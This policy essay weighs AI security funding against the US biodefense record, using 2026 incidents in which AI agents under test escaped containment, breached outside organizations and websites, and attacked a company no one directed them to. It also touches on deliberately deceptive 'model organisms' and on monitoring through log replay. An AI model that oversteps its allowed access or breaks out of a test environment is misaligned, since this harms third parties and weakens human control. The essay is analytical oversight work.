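| Test | When it happened | Who ran it | Who paid | Harm reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI | Dozens of servers entered, some private data taken |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April 2026 | Anthropic and Irregular | Anthropic | Three organizations breached, credentials and records exposed |
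| OpenAI's other test | Disclosed in August 2026 | Irregular | OpenAI | One website breached |
| Meta | Disclosed in August 2026 | Irregular | Meta | One company breached, few details |
| Google | May 2026 | Irregular | Google | Three companies breached, no damage according to Google |
| AISI | July 2026 | AISI | British government | None found |

The cases are good evidence that testing carries an accident risk, but they give only a rough idea of its size. AISI, which counted any action outside the limits, had a problem in about one run in 12, while Anthropic's review, which counted only break-ins, found one in about one run in 23,500. Many of Anthropic's runs were also properly sealed off, so the rate among runs with an open connection must have been higher. The gap between the two rates is still large enough to suggest that containment matters a great deal.

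A low risk of an incident per run can also add up. If Irregular ran 5,000 simulations before a release, and each independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an incident, the chance of at least one would be about 39 percent. Irregular believes the true rate was lower, and closing the internet connection should have lowered it much further. But developers run more tests with each generation of models, and the models are getting better at escaping their test environments, so procedures that were adequate a year ago can fail without anyone becoming more careless.

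None of this shows that security funding caused the accidents. The companies had their own reasons to test, such as deciding which safeguards a product needed. Anthropic began running cyber evaluations in February 2025. Its first known incident, in April 2026, and Google's incident that May both came before the June order that set up classified cyber testing in the United States. Government interest in AI testing began before the order and could have encouraged companies to test more, but the incident reports contain no evidence of this.

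The British case is the only one in which security money clearly paid for the test that went wrong. Without that money, the agents would not have been running in AISI's systems. But AISI's risky choices were common in the field, and private testers made similar mistakes. AISI also published its findings about a week after discovering the problem, much sooner than Google did.

Critics cannot yet show that security funding increases the risk. They would need to know whether it leads to a greater number of hazardous tests than companies would run anyway, and nobody publishes a count of such tests.

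## Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

Nobody counts hazardous AI tests, so the sixth premise depends on how closely AI resembles biodefense. The two differ most in who pays for the dangerous capability. After 2001 the federal government paid for most of the new work on select agents, because drug companies saw little profit in it. Companies build frontier AI for paying customers, and they would keep building it even if every government testing body closed.

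### Seven minutes of company spending

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Financial Times tally that Tom's Hardware reported after the companies' first-quarter results. The American testing center has a yearly budget of $10 million, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says its funding is £66 million a financial year. Together, the two bodies have about $1 for every $8,000 the companies planned to spend.

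Britain has promised much more. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on October 24, the government pledged another £120 million for AISI, which would raise the institute's yearly budget by about 60 percent if spread over three years, or nearly triple it if spent in one. According to *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the industry group techUK, the autumn Budget contained more than £415 million for AI security in all. That total equals between six and seven hours of the four companies' spending, but it is the closest parallel so far to the American biodefense surge of 2002 and 2003.

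Capital spending is a crude measure of dangerous capability, because much of it buys data centers for ordinary cloud customers and the total leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent much of their computing power. Even if only a tenth of the money went to frontier AI, though, the companies would outspend the British and American testers by about 800 to 1. Cancelling NIAID's biodefense budget in 2004 would have ended most of the new grants for work on anthrax and plague, whereas defunding both AI testing bodies would leave the models about as capable as before. So at present budgets, the critics' second premise, that security money multiplied the dangerous work, does not apply to AI as a whole.

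### What a small sum can still change

A small budget matters most where companies have no reason to spend. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, argue that governments need to find out what hostile states could do with AI models unlike any that companies sell. They expect this to require models "specifically designed, trained, and tested for their capacity to do terrible harm", and call the work morally challenging but necessary. Companies would not do it, because it is unlikely to make a profit and they lack the classified information needed.

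Zelikow and colleagues use the comparison with biodefense to defend this work. They point out that vaccine design depends on scientists who work with dangerous pathogens and sometimes develop them, which is why much of it takes place in BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories. They expect AI countermeasures to involve advanced AI in the same way. This is probably the best published argument for threat characterization in AI, but it is open to the objection that critics raised against Project Jefferson, that the defenders would be making the weapon.

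The cost would be low because a government could take a model that a company had already spent a fortune developing and train it further on special data. A sum negligible next to $725 billion could therefore create a new danger. No government is publicly known to have built such a model. In 2024, Zelikow and colleagues thought that governments still lacked the technical teams and the computers, though they saw signs of a build-up at the Energy Department's Oak Ridge laboratory.

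Small programs can also cause a large share of accidents. AISI had problems in more runs of its one July test than Anthropic found in its review. AISI defined problems more broadly, but a tester's share of spending still doesn't reliably indicate its share of the risk.

Zelikow and colleagues also describe how a small public body could do a lot of good by judging the quality of companies' expensive tests without repeating them. Courts deciding who is liable for harm often rely on expert analysis and industry standards, so a published finding that a model's dangers far outweighed its usefulness could expose its maker to enormous claims. This would give a body with $10 million some power over companies with thousands of times as much money, but only if it published its findings, and the American center has stopped publishing its reports.

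Governments can also add to AI capability without paying for it. Zelikow and colleagues want a public-private partnership on "a historic scale" that would address issues including land permits, electricity, hardware and training data. They see a public interest in helping companies grow when governments rely on them, and would ask those companies to accept obligations in return. A power connection granted on security grounds won't appear in any safety budget, though it could add more to capability than all government tests combined. Checking whether AI repeats the biodefense pattern therefore requires tracking these decisions as closely as appropriations.

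### Infections and copies

A contagious pathogen spreads without further help. If each infected person infects two others, the twentieth round of infections reaches about a million people. A model's weights are easy to copy, but a copy does nothing until someone runs it, and the available computing power limits how many copies can run at once. If each copy needed eight advanced chips (an invented figure), a thief with 80 chips could run ten copies, and a government with 80,000 could run 10,000. The damage from a stolen model therefore depends heavily on who stole it, while a lone insider with a contagious virus could start the same epidemic as a state.

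That limit weakens with time. Leicht expects that models with today's most dangerous abilities will eventually run on consumer hardware. Weights do not deteriorate, so a thief could keep them until then. The owner could never be sure of having destroyed every copy.

The comparison only partly holds for accidents. The agents in the 2026 incidents apparently ran on computers that the testers or their suppliers controlled, so staff could stop them once they noticed, as AISI did within about an hour of its alert. Nobody can stop a virus in an infected traveler that way. But stopping the agents could not undo everything they had produced, because the malware from Anthropic's test no longer depended on the model once it was public.

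AI accidents have also reached outsiders far more often. The select agent program has still recorded no illness among the general public, while AI models broke into several organizations during tests in a few months of 2026. On the evidence to date, pathogen work carries a low chance of a very large disaster, and AI testing produces frequent accidents whose worst case nobody knows. The harm from each break-in has been small so far, but that is not reassuring, because the models are improving and the pathogens mostly are not.

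AI testers have one advantage over microbiologists. A scientist needs anthrax to find out whether a drug stops it, but a tester can use a model through a monitored connection without holding its weights. The number of testers can therefore grow without adding people who could steal the model. But a tester using a model with its safeguards switched off can still do harm through the connection, as the July attack on Hugging Face showed. The advantage also mostly disappears for the work that Zelikow and colleagues propose, because training a model on classified data would probably mean keeping a copy of the model on government computers.

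The two fields also differ in how fast defenders can respond. Jynneos took 17 years to go from the first American contracts to approval. A software flaw can often be fixed within days of being found, and the test that finds it also shows defenders what to repair. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that on October 22, governments and companies around the world shut down websites to protect themselves after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Finding the flaws allowed people to fix them but also caused the emergency. Threat characterization still looks more worthwhile in cybersecurity than in biology. Where AI helps someone make a pathogen, defenders still have to wait for a vaccine.

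Khlaaf and West object to such comparisons altogether. They argue that AI is a tool for automating work or supporting decisions, not itself a weapon, which is one reason they reject the parallel with nuclear arms. Their objection is weaker now than in 2025, because OpenAI's agents have since attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. But it is still useful for thinking about containment. Unlike a virus, which is dangerous wherever it escapes, a model can't break into anything without tools and a network, so testers can control much of the danger by controlling what they connect it to.

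### Which spending the warning covers

"AI safety funding" covers work with very different hazards, just as "biodefense" covered both hospital grants and anthrax research. The biodefense warning applies to funding that gives more people access to a dangerous capability or creates a new one. It hardly applies to safeguards that block harmful requests, software that monitors models, or stronger protection for model weights.

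Alignment research is mostly in the safe group as well. Some researchers deliberately train models to deceive or misbehave so they can study the problem. They call these models "model organisms", after laboratory animals, and they are usually too weak to do much damage. If researchers began making them from the most capable systems, the work would start to resemble threat characterization and would need similar precautions.

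The British Budget is large and specific enough to sort in this way.

| British spending | Amount | Purpose | Where the biodefense warning applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Testing, research and technical standards | Tests run without safeguards |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | AI for detecting and tracking biological threats | Any hazardous biological data it collects |
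| Surveillance and countermeasures | £65 million | Watching for outbreaks, medicines for priority pathogens | Work with live pathogens |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Finding weak points in essential services | The list of weak points |
| National Cyber Shield, first phase | £60 million | AI agents for cyber defense | Agents that exceed their instructions |
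| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Investigating incidents with rogue agents | Very little |

The amounts come from HM Treasury, except the last, which comes from Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The judgments in the right-hand column are inferences from the stated purposes.

None of the money is openly for building a more dangerous model. The warning applies directly only to the £65 million, because developing countermeasures for priority pathogens is biodefense, and some of that work will probably need high-containment laboratories. The vulnerability center carries a less obvious risk, because a complete list of the weak points in a country's power grid and hospitals would be very valuable to an attacker, and anyone who can read it is a potential insider threat. But the center can shorten the list by fixing the weak points it finds, while a laboratory can't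 reduce the danger of its stored anthrax that way.

The unit that investigates rogue agents would receive about 9 percent of the £455 million in the table. In the United States, less than 2 percent of the bioweapons-related money went to preventing anyone from acquiring biological weapons. The categories differ, since the American prevention money went mostly to diplomacy and security abroad rather than investigation. Even so, Britain seems to be setting aside a larger share for oversight at the start of its expansion than the United States did.

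### Who gains from alarm

The Ames strain used in the anthrax letters came originally from the Army's institute at Fort Detrick, and by the end of the decade the Army was spending $683 million on an expansion there. The letters made the institute's work seem more necessary, even though they also suggested its security had failed.

Something similar happened in Britain in 2026. AISI lost control of its own test agents in July and was promised £120 million in October. The Straits Times reports that concern about AI safety had grown after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were involved in security incidents during testing. In September it emerged that a rogue OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government website for health statistics. The same two companies will now give the new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, which could exceed the £165 million of public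 money in the whole biosecurity initiative.

The credits are worth less than they sound because companies value them at the price customers pay, rather than at the cost of running the models. They also bring the companies into a public laboratory, which may come to depend on their products. Industry also wanted some of the public money. techUK had asked for more AISI funding in its Budget submission and called the result "a welcome win".

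None of this is evidence that anyone wanted an incident. Alarm has also hurt the companies. OpenAI paused training and faces a lawsuit, and Anthropic had to withdraw a product for a time. In Leicht's innocent explanation, the most safety-conscious organizations have had the worst accidents because they are the ones with access to the most capable models. He expects that to change as other developers catch up. The same could be said of Fort Detrick, which had the anthrax because its job was to defend against it.

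Even if everyone acts in good faith, treating an accident at a testing body as proof that the threat is grave creates a bad incentive. The body has less reason to fear its own failures, and the government may reward it before finding out what went wrong. Britain could easily reduce that risk by releasing part of AISI's new money only after METR's independent review of the July incident is finished and public.

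AI companies also keep a good deal of control over who checks them, whereas a university that handles select agents can't dismiss its federal inspector. The Associated Press reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted independent evaluation firms, but that the companies can limit the firms' access or stop using them.

### The cost of refusing the security argument

The biodefense record supports the case for keeping AI safety away from security money and security language less than it first seems to. Fifteen American laboratories already held the Ames strain before the 2001 anthrax letters, when biodefense was small and received little outside attention. Fear led Congress to pass the laws requiring registration of select agent stocks and checks on who may handle them. Without that fear, laboratories would have kept the same pathogens under weaker rules.

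Refusing security funding would leave even more unguarded in AI than in biodefense, because the companies would carry on. They paid for most of the tests that went wrong in 2026, and their customers and investors will pay for the next ones. A company acting alone may also be unable to provide some protections. Zelikow and colleagues cite RAND's work on security levels for AI systems, which concluded that the highest level, meant to withstand the most capable state attackers, "does not seem feasible without significant government assistance".

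The record supports distinguishing security as a reason for rules from security as a reason for research budgets. In the mid-2000s the government spent about a hundred times as much on NIAID's biodefense research as on CDC's oversight of select agents. The rules probably lowered the risk per person, while the research money increased the amount of work. An AI safety advocate could support similar rules, such as security checks and incident reporting, and still oppose paying for models designed to do harm.

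New funding and new government authority tend to arrive together, as they did in the Bioterrorism Act of 2002. American AI policy in 2026 suggests that governments can separate them. Officials gained authority over frontier models without a surge in funding, though much of that authority is informal or classified. Leicht warns that Congress often hands more power to the executive when it acts late, and cites the USA PATRIOT Act as an example. That act also set the first restrictions on who could have access to select agents, so a hurried security law can contain a rule worth keeping.

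The security argument also draws attention away from other harms. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute in New York, told the Associated Press that the administration's framing overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. In one recent case, an AI agent sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, said there is still no standard way to test how safely agents behave in everyday tasks such as booking a flight. A tester who only checks that the flight is booked can miss a serious mistake along the way. Similar checks on an agent's intermediate steps might have revealed OpenAI's problems earlier, so even a government interested only in security has reason to pay for this routine testing.

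### Five design choices and how far AI has them

The biodefense record supports five arrangements. None fully exists for AI.

| Arrangement | Pathogen laboratories | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One body that counts total risk | None, though GAO asked for one in 2009 | None |
| Funder separate from inspector | Partly: the regulators also run laboratories but inspect each other's | Rarely: developers pay most of their testers |
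| Limit on sites and people | No cap, but everyone needs federal approval | No cap, no public count |
| Public incident reports | Yearly national totals | Mostly voluntary, one organization at a time |
| Evaluation of screening | None when GAO reported in 2009 | None published |

The Super Intelligence Force, which has to report on AI's risks, is the closest American candidate for a body that assesses total risk. President Trump has also asked his science advisers for a report on the risks, according to the Associated Press. But GAO proposed a permanent role, and one-off reports soon go out of date. Neither project is known to include a count of hazardous tests or of the people who run them.

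Such a body would need to measure both individual and societal risk, which Chauncey Starr, the engineer Khlaaf and West rely on, treated separately. Individual risk is one person's yearly chance of death, and societal risk is the chance of an event that kills many people. A needlestick is an individual risk and an escaped pandemic virus is a societal one, and a laboratory system can reduce either while increasing the other. AI testing has no agreed measure for either. The body could supply the numbers, but it should not decide how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and West want democratic institutions to decide that, as do Zelikow and colleagues, who agree with them on little else.

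Separating funders from inspectors is harder in AI than it was in biodefense, because the expertise sits in the companies and the few firms they hire. The White House wants American companies to lead the world, and it is also drawing the government's testing center closer. According to a report relayed by CNA, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the center about six months before the planned transfer of its senior staff. A White House official cited trouble coordinating with the Commerce Department. That may be the real reason for the transfer, but the move leaves the testers reporting to people who have a stake in the results.

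Britain has a milder conflict of interest. The Budget that expanded AISI also allocated £140 million to support British AI companies and buy from them. The new National Agentic Security Unit could become a useful check if it can investigate AISI as well as private developers. Zelikow and colleagues would separate evaluators from regulators, partly so that companies will trust the evaluators with secrets. They say the government must regulate the safety of evaluation work as it does work with the most extreme biohazards, but they don't say who would inspect the evaluators.

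For AI, capping how many people may use a leading model without its safeguards makes more sense than limiting the number of sites, since the Irregular cases showed the danger of concentrating tests in one place. A cap would first require a register of those people, and companies already have most of the information because they issue the accounts. The executive order of June 2026 makes a start on controlling access by letting officials help choose which trusted partners see a new model early, but it covers organizations rather than named people.

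Public incident reports would be the easiest to set up. AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts, more informative than anything the Federal Select Agent Program releases about a single accident. But they did so by choice, and Google took much longer to do so. A California law passed in 2025 requires large developers to report certain serious incidents to the state, though its definition of these incidents is narrow enough to miss many test accidents. Britain may go further. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the government is planning changes to legislation and a new system for responding to AI incidents. Lawmakers who want honest reports should separate them from punishment as far as they can, since laboratory workers have often stayed silent for fear of losing grants.

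AI developers could evaluate their screening better than laboratories ever have. They keep logs of what their models did, so they can run a new monitoring system on the logs of an old attack and measure how quickly it detects the attack. OpenAI did roughly this after the Hugging Face break-in. The Army could not rerun Bruce Ivins's career to test the screening rules it adopted in 2003. However, replaying logs does not test people, and a new model may misbehave in ways that no log contains. For staff, an outside auditor could start with simple checks, such as whether employees lose access to model weights on the day they leave.
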